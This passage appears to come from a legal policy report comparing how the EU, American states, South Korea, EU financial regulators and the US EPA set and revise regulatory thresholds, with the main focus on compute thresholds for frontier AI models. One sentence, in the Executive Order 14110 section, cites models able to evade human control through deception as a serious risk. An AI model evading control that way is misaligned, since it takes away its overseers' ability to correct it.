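*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold for systemic risk, to ease the burden on their own firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist prominent in AI safety, supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism, presumably stronger than the one in Article 52(2). The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 at a meeting of the AI Board, their coordinating body under the Act. The Commission preferred to keep the threshold out of the wider simplification of EU digital law, which may be why the Digital Omnibus did not change it.

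In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published six studies on how to classify general-purpose models. Outside experts had worked on them between September 2024 and June 2025 in close contact with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules (Joint Research Centre, 2025). The studies are advice, and the one on compute carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

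In that study, published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend reviewing the compute threshold at regular intervals, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. They also propose that providers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training, and call for clearer guidance on how certain a provider must be that a model will cross the threshold. Early notification would let the Commission forecast how many models are about to cross the threshold, which could help it decide whether a revision is necessary.

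Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) worked on the capability standard, starting with a table of many models' scores on varied benchmarks. They use principal components analysis to find the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Since a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others, a few such sums can replace the table. The Commission could then use these sums to check whether a model matches the most advanced ones, regardless of how much compute it took to train.

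Such a scale would give Article 51(1)(a) the precision it lacks, but it would need regular updates. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose one every six months, with a multidisciplinary group of experts overseeing the choice of benchmarks. They also suggest measures to stop companies from deliberately scoring low to stay under a capability threshold. A delegated act takes at least about six months, so a list of benchmarks written into one could be due for an update by the time it took effect. The Commission could put the method in a delegated act and the list in its guidelines, but only if the list was not in effect a binding rule.

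Two other studies consider criteria beyond general capability. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes a double trigger combining a capability test with benchmarks for particular dangers such as cyberattacks, but describes those benchmarks as still in development. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Reach matters for harms such as bias, which a popular model can spread even if it is far from the frontier. A higher compute threshold would not address these harms, so the Commission would have to rely more on designating models individually.

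Designation, however, depends on Annex XIII, and the Commission postponed work on it. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal document gave low priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. LexisNexis, summarising the same document, listed these criteria among the postponed items but the review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. It was unclear whether the Commission had ruled out adopting the postponed items in 2026.

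The update was a priority, but the Commission had still not committed to it by 9 April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Experts and governments had urged an update, and dozens of models seemed likely to cross the threshold within months. The article describes the case as an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market without making the law unpredictable. Predictability is a fair concern, because a provider planning a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations needs to know whether the additional duties will apply, and the run may take as long as the procedure for changing the threshold.

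The delay became more important on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some about safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

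As of December 2026, the threshold appears to be unchanged. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes the AI Board's meeting on 18 November but mentions no proposal to revise the threshold. Even if the Commission adopted a revision in December, the objection period would normally last until March 2027. The Commission also does not appear to have announced the designation of any model, although Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

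Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. The Commission would also need to be able to verify these claims to revise the threshold well.

### Clearing thresholds for derivatives

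EU financial law has a more developed way of starting a review. Firms whose positions exceed a clearing threshold must clear certain derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as an interest rate or a raw material. Clearing places a central institution between buyer and seller to cover the loss if one of them fails. Like a compute threshold, a clearing threshold uses size as a proxy for danger to others.

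The European Commission's *Règlement délégué (UE) …/... de la Commission du 14.7.2026* (2026) sets new thresholds for firms' derivatives positions. For interest-rate derivatives, for example, the threshold is €3 billion for a firm's total position and €2.2 billion for its uncleared position. The threshold for total positions applies only to financial firms. It is meant to cover those that have very large portfolios but would otherwise fall outside the rules because they clear most of their trades.

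To choose the thresholds for uncleared positions, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) started from the firms and the value of contracts that the existing rules covered. It then simulated how coverage would change at different thresholds for each of five classes of derivatives. The AI Office could run similar simulations using a list of models and their estimated compute, although its data would be much poorer.

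The same regulation contains a trigger for the next revision. At least once a year, ESMA must examine seven indicators:

- the prices of the assets behind the derivatives
- the volatility of those prices
- the share of transactions that firms clear
- the share of firms that clear them
- inflation
- general financial conditions
- geopolitical and economic policy uncertainty

If ESMA finds significant changes, it must review the thresholds. The regulation does not define "significant", so ESMA has considerable discretion, but it must still check for changes. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission decides both whether a change is necessary and when to consider one. Comparable indicators for AI might include the compute used for the leading models, the number of models above the threshold and the share of compute used for post-training.

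A mandatory review can still be slow. The law that required the new clearing thresholds took effect on 24 December 2024 and gave ESMA six months to draft them. ESMA delivered its final report on 25 February 2026, eight months late, and the Commission adopted the draft without changes on 14 July. Almost 19 months passed before the objection period began, longer than the slow estimate for the AI threshold, though the task included new calculations for several markets.

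ESMA could write a binding trigger because the legislature had expressly instructed it to. Article 51(3) contains no such instruction, so a binding trigger for the AI threshold would probably require an amendment to the Act. The Commission could still use its guidelines to publish its own indicators and a yearly date for checking them, without waiting for Parliament or the Council.

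## Who may revise thresholds in American and Korean AI law

The European Commission can change its compute threshold but has no deadline for doing so. In the United States, one Californian bill would have required an agency to issue new figures every year, but under the law California eventually enacted, an agency only gives advice. In South Korea, the president sets the threshold by decree. Almost all of these laws use 10^26 operations, a figure that began as a stopgap.

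### The stopgap in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order defined a "dual-use foundation model", its term for a frontier model, in two ways. The broad definition, which *Legal Considerations* reproduces, covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. Models that could easily be modified to do these things also qualified, and safeguards against misuse did not exempt a model.

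A developer could not reliably tell from this definition, before training, whether it would have to report. The order therefore instructed the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly as needed. Until the department did so, companies had to report under the order's interim compute thresholds of 10^26 and 10^23 operations.

The department could choose the conditions as well as the numbers, so it could have added test scores or dropped compute. But its power came from an executive order, which President Trump revoked after about 15 months. If Congress had granted the power by statute, he would have needed a new act of Congress to remove it.

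### Yearly figures under SB 1047

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the bill's two compute thresholds by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. Until 2027, the bill set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, alongside the $100 million cost floor. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

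The bill required the agency to target models that pose a significant risk of causing or enabling critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The agency had to consider how much compute developers had used for models reasonably likely to cause such harm. It also had to consider thresholds in federal law and the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies.

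A new Board of Frontier Models would then have had to approve the regulations. The governor would have appointed five of its nine members, including experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity, and the two houses of the legislature would have chosen the other four. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

If the agency missed the first deadline or the board withheld its approval, the original definition would have stayed in force until the agency adopted a regulation. Developers would always have had a rule to follow, but delay would also have benefited anyone who preferred the original figures.

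The agency could not change the cost floor, which rose only with inflation, and this would have limited what it could achieve by changing the compute threshold. Let T be the agency's threshold in operations, and M/p the number of operations the cost floor would buy, where M is the floor and p the price of an operation. A covered model had to exceed both T and M/p. At first, the agency would have had some room to cover more models by lowering T, but that room would have shrunk as computing became cheaper and M/p rose. Suppose M/p had reached 10^26 and prices then fell by a factor of 1.5 a year. After two years, M/p would have been 2.25 × 10^26, and cutting T to 10^25 would have covered no additional models.

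The agency could still have raised T to exclude harmless models, but it would have had little power to cover dangerous models that were cheap to train. The equivalence test in the May 2024 draft would have covered those models.

Governor Gavin Newsom made a related criticism when he vetoed the bill. He warned that smaller, specialised models could prove as dangerous as the ones it covered, and said that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. The agency could have updated the bill's compute figures yearly but could not have replaced compute with another measure, so the updates would not have resolved his concern about smaller models. The law he signed a year later gives no agency the power to change even the compute figures.

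### SB 53 and the Department of Technology

SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

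All frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments.

Earlier versions of California's SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the removal of this power among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators replaced the power with a duty for the Department of Technology to advise. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

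The duty is in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must assess recent evidence and recommend whether and how to update the three definitions. It must take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
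- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them
- how simple it is to determine who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

The last three factors favour thresholds based on compute over those based on test results. According to the Assembly committee, the department may also recommend criteria based on capability, but it would have to explain why a better measure of danger justified an answer that came later and was more complicated.

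Under the same section, the definition of a frontier model should cover models at the frontier of AI development, and the definition of a large frontier developer should cover companies with ample resources. SB 1047 instead targeted models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. As with Article 51(3) of the AI Act, a threshold that tracks the frontier may need to rise while one that tracks danger needs to fall.

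The committee assumes in its analysis that the compute needed for a dangerous model may decrease, which suggests lowering the threshold. The department could defend that reading because SB 53 as a whole is concerned with catastrophic risk, but the wording of the frontier model definition supports the opposite reading, so the department will have to choose between them.

### Why the department's report changes nothing by itself

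A recommendation from the department has no legal effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53* notes that the Legislature must adopt any update. Section 22757.14 requires the department to submit its report, but does not require the Legislature to vote on the recommendations or respond to them. If legislators do nothing, the thresholds stay at 10^26 operations and $500 million indefinitely.

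Changing the definition would take time even if the Legislature were willing. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, three months after the governor signed it. If the Legislature acted on the first report during 2027 and followed the same calendar, the new definition would apply from January 2028, a year after the report. By then, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the time of the report would take about 3.3 × 10^25 if efficiency improved threefold a year, or about 1.7 × 10^25 if it improved sixfold.

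There are arguments for keeping the decision with legislators. *Legal Considerations* observes that agencies can update definitions more easily, but that a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is open to fewer court challenges. An outdated threshold in SB 53 also does fairly little harm, because the law's duties are light and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. This last argument will weaken if the Legislature later adds stricter duties without changing who may update the definitions.

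The California Department of Technology began work on the first report in 2026. It invited anyone to comment on the three definitions through an online form, and considered only comments that arrived before 1 June. Its consultation page listed the existing definitions but proposed no new ones. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of official reports, showed no filing as of early August 2026. Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models to exceed 10^26 operations by the report's deadline, so the first report may have to address a threshold that covers many more models than it did in 2025.

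### New York and Illinois

New York has already revised its definitions once, by passing another statute. The governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislative leaders to amend it. According to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), a legislator introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and the second chamber passed it on 11 March. The governor signed it on 27 March, before the Act had taken effect. The amendment added California's revenue test. The Act's definition of a frontier model uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

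The amendment took 80 days from introduction to signature, less than the quickest estimate for changing the European threshold. But the governor and the leaders of both chambers had already agreed on its content, which moved New York closer to a definition California had already enacted. A state that wanted to depart from the common definition would probably need longer to reach agreement. According to The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), New York also planned an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services as part of the same agreement.

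Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. In its summary, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the law firm Latham & Watkins describes the act's thresholds as materially identical to those in California and New York.

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), a related bill from February, directed the state's technology department to review the definitions and recommend updates. The Senate-passed version of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is less specific. It requires the state's emergency management agency to report on AI safety every year from 1 January 2029 and to include "recommended updates to this Act, if any", which the agency can do without examining the compute threshold. This version doesn't give the agency power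 to change the definitions or list factors for it to weigh.

Identical thresholds make compliance easier, since a developer can determine its status in all three states at once, but they make it harder for one state to act alone. If California lowered its threshold to 3 × 10^25, some developers would have duties there but not in New York or Illinois, which would give them a reason to oppose the change. All three legislatures might agree that 10^26 was out of date and still each wait for another to move first.

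### South Korea's presidential decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree. The decree imposes safety duties on "high-performance AI". *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), an overview by the law firm Cooley, gives the threshold as at least 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which drafted the decree, chose the figure partly with the American standard in mind.

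Compute may not be the only criterion, since the International Trade Administration, a US government agency that advises exporters, also lists state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. If a model must meet all the criteria, lowering the compute threshold would cover fewer additional models than it would if compute were the only one. An older model could also leave the category once its technology was no longer state of the art.

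The ministry had published a draft by September 2025. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that comments during the public notice period focused on the definitions, among other issues, but that the ministry would keep the decree largely as drafted. The ministry refused to suspend companies' obligations but promised flexible enforcement and a temporary suspension of fines. The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, and it took effect the next day.

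The Korean government needed about four months to turn a draft of the whole decree into binding law. Changing one number should take no longer and would not need a vote in the National Assembly. But the government can weaken the threshold as easily as strengthen it.

The ministry's evidence about which models meet the threshold is questionable. Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no Korean or foreign model met the standard, although the government expected some to do so soon. Maldonado, however, names Grok 3, released seven months earlier, as the first model past 10^26. The ministry may also have applied the other criteria, or it may have relied on developers' disclosures. In either case, being able to revise the threshold quickly by decree helps only if the government knows which models the threshold covers.

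### Worries about agency discretion

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) discuss why legislators hesitate to delegate the threshold figure, even though delegation would allow faster updates. They wrote for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) while the experts Newsom convened after the veto were finishing their report. They call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy.

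Companies could be unable to plan if an agency can make large or sudden changes to thresholds. Arnold and Bernardo recommend reviews at regular intervals, with a set procedure and consistent timelines. They also want agencies to be able to act quickly between reviews when necessary, which leaves companies with some uncertainty. A statute could reduce that uncertainty by specifying what counts as necessary.

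An agency might also overreach by using a law about extreme risks to regulate ordinary chatbots, or by increasing the number of covered models a thousandfold. To prevent this, Arnold and Bernardo propose a purpose clause that limits future updates. The clause could, for example, allow updates to cover only models that are the most advanced in at least one field or that substantially increase the risk of a specified harm. It could also tell the agency to exclude models that it is confident pose little or no risk. Such a clause would not have prevented the conflict between tracking the frontier and tracking danger, since the first example allows an agency to do either. A legislature that wants the agency to track only one needs to specify which.

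The last concern is that state agencies may lack the staff or knowledge to update a technical definition. Arnold and Bernardo would choose a competent agency and give it money, data and access to experts. California's choice of the Department of Technology shows why the concern is serious. According to the Assembly committee, the department's existing job is to approve and oversee the state's information technology projects. Officials can't learn from that work how much compute a developer needs for a dangerous model.

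SB 53 contains most of the safeguards that Arnold and Bernardo recommend, including yearly reviews, a stated purpose, criteria and public input. These safeguards apply to an agency's duty to advise, where a mistake would do little damage because the advice could not bind anyone. The final SB 1047 combined similar safeguards with a binding power. Arnold and Bernardo write that the bill had no updating mechanism apart from an inflation adjustment, but its text contradicts them.

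They also suggest exemptions for individual models, similar to the one in Article 52(2) of the AI Act. A developer might be exempted from certain duties if its model had been in use for months without materially adding to a particular risk, or if people had stopped using it. Exemptions would help when a threshold covers too many models, but they would not impose duties on the developer of a dangerous model below the threshold.

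### Following a later federal definition

A state could avoid revising its own threshold by adopting whatever definition federal law uses. Members of Congress had introduced frontier-model bills by the time California enacted SB 53, so a federal definition was a realistic possibility. The legal difficulty depends on whether the state adopts a definition that already exists or one that federal officials may write later.

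Suppose a state statute defines "frontier model" as a federal law defined it on a fixed date. State legislators can read that definition before they vote, and adopting it is an ordinary legislative choice. Now suppose the statute instead adopts the federal definition "as amended from time to time". If a federal agency later raises its threshold from 10^26 to 10^27, the state statute's duties no longer apply to models between the two thresholds, although nobody in the state decided on that change.

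State constitutions give state legislatures the power to make state law. An open-ended reference to federal law arguably hands part of that power to Congress or a federal agency, which the state's voters cannot hold to account in the same way. Courts in some states treat this as an unlawful delegation, while others are more permissive, especially if the legislature has made the main policy choices itself. The question is separate from the limits on what Congress may delegate to federal agencies, because it arises under each state's constitution.

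Tying a state law to a federal threshold also carries a practical risk, because federal officials may choose the threshold for a different purpose, such as export control, or abolish it. A state that had used the definition in Executive Order 14110 would have had to work out whether its law still covered anything when the order was revoked in January 2025.

SB 53 avoids the problem because a federal definition becomes state law only if the Legislature adopts it. The Department of Technology must align its recommendations with a definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53.

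The Senate's version of Illinois SB 315 lets developers comply by following certain federal standards, but it doesn't let those standards change the state's thresholds. The state's emergency management agency designates federal laws, regulations or guidance whose safety standards are substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and a breach of that standard becomes a breach of state law. If a federal standard later becomes too weak, the agency must update its guidance. The agency is therefore responsible for checking each standard, although a developer might benefit from a weakened one until the agency noticed.

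In the table below, the last column gives the outcome if the responsible body never acts.

| Law | Decision-maker | Trigger | Procedure | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | Commerce Department | regularly, as needed | department defines technical conditions | placeholders of 10^26 and 10^23 apply |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Government Operations Agency, for compute figures only | 1 January 2027, then yearly | regulation, with approval from the Board of Frontier Models | original compute figures stay |
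| California SB 53 | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | yearly report from 1 January 2027, with no duty to act on it | new statute | 10^26 and $500 million stay |
| New York RAISE Act (the change of March 2026) | legislature and governor | political agreement | amending statute | existing definitions stay |
| Illinois SB 315 (Senate version) | General Assembly, advised by the emergency management agency | yearly report from 1 January 2029, with recommendations optional | new statute | 10^26 and $500 million stay |
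| South Korea AI Basic Act | president, on the science ministry's draft | government's initiative | decree, after public notice | 10^26 stays |

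## Scheduled review in environmental law

American air quality law has the most developed system for revising limits as scientific evidence changes. Like California's vetoed SB 1047, the Clean Air Act requires an agency to reconsider certain numbers on a schedule and lets it change them by regulation. In 1970 Congress gave the agency the power to set and revise the numbers, and in 1977 it added the schedule, so there are nearly fifty years of results to examine.

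The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS), which limit the concentration of six common pollutants in outdoor air. Primary standards protect health, including that of sensitive groups such as asthmatics, children and the elderly, according to EPA's *NAAQS Table*. Secondary standards protect other things, such as visibility, crops and buildings. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program cites an EPA estimate that total emissions of the six pollutants fell by 71% between 1980 and 2021 while the economy grew by 182%, though other rules and cleaner technology contributed to the fall.

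### The review cycle

In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to national air rules, describes how a review works. EPA staff first compile an Integrated Science Assessment, a survey of the research on a pollutant's effects. The Act requires the review's scientific basis to reflect the latest knowledge.

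Staff then estimate how much harm would remain under the existing standard and under stricter ones. For deaths from long-term exposure, a common formula is

deaths avoided = D × (1 − e^(−βx)),

where D is the number of deaths a year, x is the fall in concentration and β measures how steeply the death rate rises with pollution. Suppose studies find that an extra 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air (µg/m³) raises the death rate by 6%. Then β is ln(1.06)/10, or about 0.0058. In a city with 10,000 deaths a year, a fall of 3 µg/m³ would prevent about 173 of them. A policy assessment uses such estimates to identify the standards that the evidence could support.

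The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), a panel of seven outside experts, reviews this work and recommends whether to change the standard. Its advice is due about a year before EPA's deadline. The Administrator, the presidential appointee who runs EPA, makes the decision but must explain any important departure from the committee's recommendations. EPA then issues a final rule through ordinary rulemaking.

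In the Clean Air Act, Congress set the test that air quality standards must meet and the schedule for reviewing them, but left EPA to set the pollution limits. A primary standard must be "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". EPA had to complete a thorough review by 31 December 1980 and must complete another every five years, making whatever revisions are appropriate. After a review, the Administrator can leave the standard unchanged.

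### Whitman v. American Trucking

In July 1997, the EPA tightened the ozone standard and set its first limits on fine particles. Companies and several states sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the dispute in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001).

The challengers based their constitutional argument on the fact that neither pollutant has a known safe level, so any standard above zero allows some harm. EPA could defend a limit of 15 over 16 by pointing out that less pollution is safer, but the same reason would justify 14, or zero. Under the Constitution, Congress can give an agency this kind of decision only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. In 1999, the D.C. Circuit held that EPA had found no such principle in the Act and sent the standards back so the agency could develop one.

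The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. Justice Antonin Scalia rejected the appeals court's remedy. If Congress had given away too much legislative power, EPA could not cure the problem by using only part of it, because choosing which part to use would itself be a legislative act. The statute itself had to give EPA enough guidance, and Scalia concluded that it did. He read "requisite" to mean sufficient but not more than necessary, which rules out standards stricter or weaker than health requires.

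The Court had struck down only two statutes for lack of an intelligible principle, both in 1935, and had upheld much vaguer ones, including one that called for regulating broadcasting in the public interest. Scalia agreed that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power, and substantial guidance for standards that affect the whole economy. But Congress did not have to specify how much harm was too much. He wrote that the Clean Air Act "fits comfortably within the scope of discretion permitted by our ...".

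The Court also held that EPA could not weigh the cost of compliance, rejecting industry's argument that it should have. The Act directs EPA to base primary standards on health, while other sections expressly mention cost, and the Court would not assume that Congress had hidden such an important factor in words like "requisite". Justice Stephen Breyer agreed in a concurrence but added that EPA did not have to eliminate every risk regardless of economic cost. States can consider cost later, when they choose which sources of pollution to control.

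On remand, the D.C. Circuit upheld the standards in 2002, almost five years after EPA issued them. According to Oxford University Press, the judge who had dissented in 1999 wrote the opinion.

### Fine particles from 15 to 12 to 9

Fine particles, or PM2.5, measure no more than 2.5 micrometres across and can travel deep into the lungs. Since 1997, EPA has made five decisions about the annual limit:

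| Final rule published | Annual limit | Time since previous rule |
|---|---|---|
| July 1997 | 15 µg/m³, the first limit | |
| October 2006 | 15 µg/m³ kept | 9 years 3 months |
| January 2013 (signed December 2012) | 12 µg/m³ | 6 years 3 months |
| December 2020 | 12 µg/m³ kept | 7 years 11 months |
| March 2024 | 9 µg/m³ | 3 years 3 months |

The first three intervals average almost eight years. Only the last is shorter than five, and it followed a revision that EPA chose to make outside the schedule.

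When EPA misses a deadline, the old limit remains in force. But because the review is compulsory, anyone can sue to make the agency finish it. *NAAQS* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes such suits as frequent. EPA completed the rule that lowered the limit to 12 partly because of a court order and a consent agreement, according to Esworthy's *Air Quality* (2015).

The duty to give reasons also contributed to that reduction. In 2006, the Administrator kept the limit at 15 although CASAC had recommended 13 to 14. The D.C. Circuit sent the decision back in 2009 because EPA had not adequately explained why 15 was protective enough. The committee could not overrule the Administrator, but the judges could compare his reasons with its advice.

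Seeking more advice can also delay a revision. The Congressional Research Service's *Ozone Air Quality Standards* (2010) reports that EPA proposed a stricter ozone standard in January 2010, then announced in December that it would wait until July 2011 for further recommendations from its scientific advisers. President Obama then asked the agency to withdraw the proposal, and it did not tighten the standard until 2015. EPA also had no deadline for finishing the proposal, because it was made outside the review schedule.

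Speeding up a review saved time but produced a less durable decision. In 2018, EPA announced measures to speed up its reviews and disbanded a specialist panel that had advised staff on particulate matter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020). EPA finished the particulate matter review just before the statutory deadline of 31 December 2020. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee had split over whether to lower the annual limit for fine particles, and the Administrator kept it at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. Six months later, under a new president, EPA announced that it would reconsider the decision.

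### The evidence for 9

The main evidence for a lower limit came from cohort studies, in which researchers follow a large group of people for years and compare death rates between those who breathe more polluted air and those who breathe cleaner air, after adjusting for other differences between them. Each study reports the average concentration its subjects breathed. Researchers are most confident about the effects near this average because they have the most data there.

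In 2020, the Administrator gave weight to the mean of these averages across studies that relied on air monitors. That mean was 13.5 µg/m³, above the limit of 12. He also thought the studies had important uncertainties, as did the committee members who favoured keeping the limit.

His successor had more evidence and used it differently. New studies accounted better for other possible causes of the deaths, and some examined whether health improved after pollution fell. He also gave weight to studies that used hybrid models, which combine monitor readings with other data, such as satellite measurements, to estimate pollution where there are no monitors. The lowest average in any key American study was now 9.3 µg/m³, and he set the standard slightly below it, at 9. All the members of CASAC, most of them new, agreed that 12 was too high. A majority recommended 8 to 10, and a minority 10 to 11.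 One of the two members who had served during the earlier review had supported keeping the limit at 12 at that time.

The change of method mattered at least as much as the new data. One study with an average of 9.3 has little effect on the mean of many studies, but it determines the minimum. The newer method could also lead to further reductions, because the lowest average will fall as later cohorts breathe cleaner air. If researchers still find harm at those levels, EPA will have a reason to lower the standard again. But the Clean Air Act, unlike the Delaney Clause, leaves that decision to the Administrator's judgment.

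Industry groups argued that EPA's own reasoning supported a standard of 10 µg/m³. An area must meet the standard at its most polluted monitor, so most residents breathe cleaner air than the standard requires. EPA had calculated that a standard could be 15 to 18% above a study's average and still generally keep people's exposure below that average. For an average of 9.3, this gives 10.7 to 11.0 µg/m³. The Administrator replied that he wanted to protect people living where pollution was worst. The D.C. Circuit accepted this as a permissible choice, though the evidence would also have supported others.

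EPA estimated that the stricter standard would prevent 4,500 premature deaths and more than 800,000 cases of asthma symptoms, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot* (2026). The agency under President Trump objected that the rule would cost "hundreds of millions, if not billions of dollars". Under *Whitman*, however, EPA could not use cost as a reason to choose a weaker standard.

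### The dispute over the 2024 standard

Twenty-five Republican-led states and a group of business organisations challenged the new standard. The Biden administration defended it in court in December 2024. After President Trump took office, EPA asked the judges to wait while it reviewed the rule, and twice said it intended to replace the rule through a new rulemaking. In November 2025, EPA instead asked the judges to strike the rule down.

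EPA and the challengers argued that the agency could not revise a standard early without the thorough review that the Act requires every five years. EPA had prepared only a supplement to its 2019 science assessment, concentrating on studies likely to affect the result. On 26 June 2026, a unanimous panel of the D.C. Circuit rejected the argument. The judges relied on two provisions:

- The 1970 text allows EPA to revise a standard in the same way that it issued it.
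- The 1977 amendment requires a "thorough review" every five years, but its next sentence, which allows earlier revisions, omits the word "thorough".

The judges reasoned that Congress had added the five-year deadline to keep standards from falling too far behind the science. Requiring a full review before every early revision would defeat that purpose by preventing EPA from responding promptly to new studies. An early revision must still meet the statutory test, and EPA must still complete a thorough review every five years. The latest review was due under the statute on 31 December 2025, and EPA does not appear to have completed it.

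The challengers also argued that EPA must consider cost when deciding whether to revise a standard, though they conceded that under Whitman it must ignore cost when choosing the number. The court rejected this argument because considering cost at the earlier stage would have the same forbidden effect. EPA also did not have to show that every area could meet the standard, because the Act deals with that difficulty during enforcement.

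The Harvard program's *Quick Takes* describes EPA's request as part of a wider pattern in which the Trump administration asks courts to strike down rules that it would otherwise have to repeal through notice and comment. Lawyers at Bracewell (2026) point out that the ruling also lets EPA reopen the particle standard without a thorough review. EPA could even propose a higher limit, since the Clean Air Act, unlike the law on drinking water, does not forbid weakening a standard. But it would have to respond to the health evidence and could not use cost to justify the change.

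On 28 August 2026, the challengers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, one of the petitioners, the petition raises both the thorough-review question and the question of cost in early revisions. In a supporting brief, *Amicus Brief*, Shapiro and Burrus argue that many places cannot meet the standard because wildfires account for 44% of the particles nationwide. But the Act lets states ask EPA to disregard readings affected by exceptional events such as wildfires. By early October, the Court had apparently not decided whether to take the case.

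Meanwhile, the standard has had limited practical effect. EPA must decide within two years which areas meet a new standard, and states don't have to plan how to clean up the areas that fail until it has done so. EPA missed the deadline of 7 February 2026. On 17 July, a federal judge in California ordered it to finish by 6 February 2027 (Jones, 2026, *EPA PM2.5 Ruling Sets 2027 Compliance Path*). EPA is appealing (Lotshaw, 2026, *EPA Appeals Order To Determine Soot Standard Compliance*). An area that fails the standard normally has until the end of the sixth calendar year after its classification to comply, so classification in 2027 instead of 2026 would move the compliance deadline from 2032 to 2033.

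Litigation can delay a revision even when no court rules on it. Environmental groups and others challenged the 2020 decision to keep the limit at 12, but EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to put the case on hold in February 2021 and obtained eight extensions. By June 2026, the case had been pending for more than five years, longer than the review cycle.

### The endangerment finding

Some environmental limits depend on a formal finding and lose their legal basis if the agency withdraws it. Under section 202 of the Clean Air Act, EPA must regulate emissions from new vehicles if it judges that they contribute to air pollution that may reasonably be expected to endanger public health or welfare. In Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act and that EPA had to decide on scientific grounds whether they endanger people. In 2009, EPA found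 that six of them did. This finding supported vehicle standards under three successive administrations, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*.

On 12 February 2026, less than seven months after proposing the repeal, EPA repealed the finding and all federal greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles and engines. It argued mainly that the Act did not authorise vehicle standards meant to address global climate change, so it did not have to show that the science behind the finding was wrong. If the courts agree with EPA's reading, a later administration could not restore the standards without new legislation.

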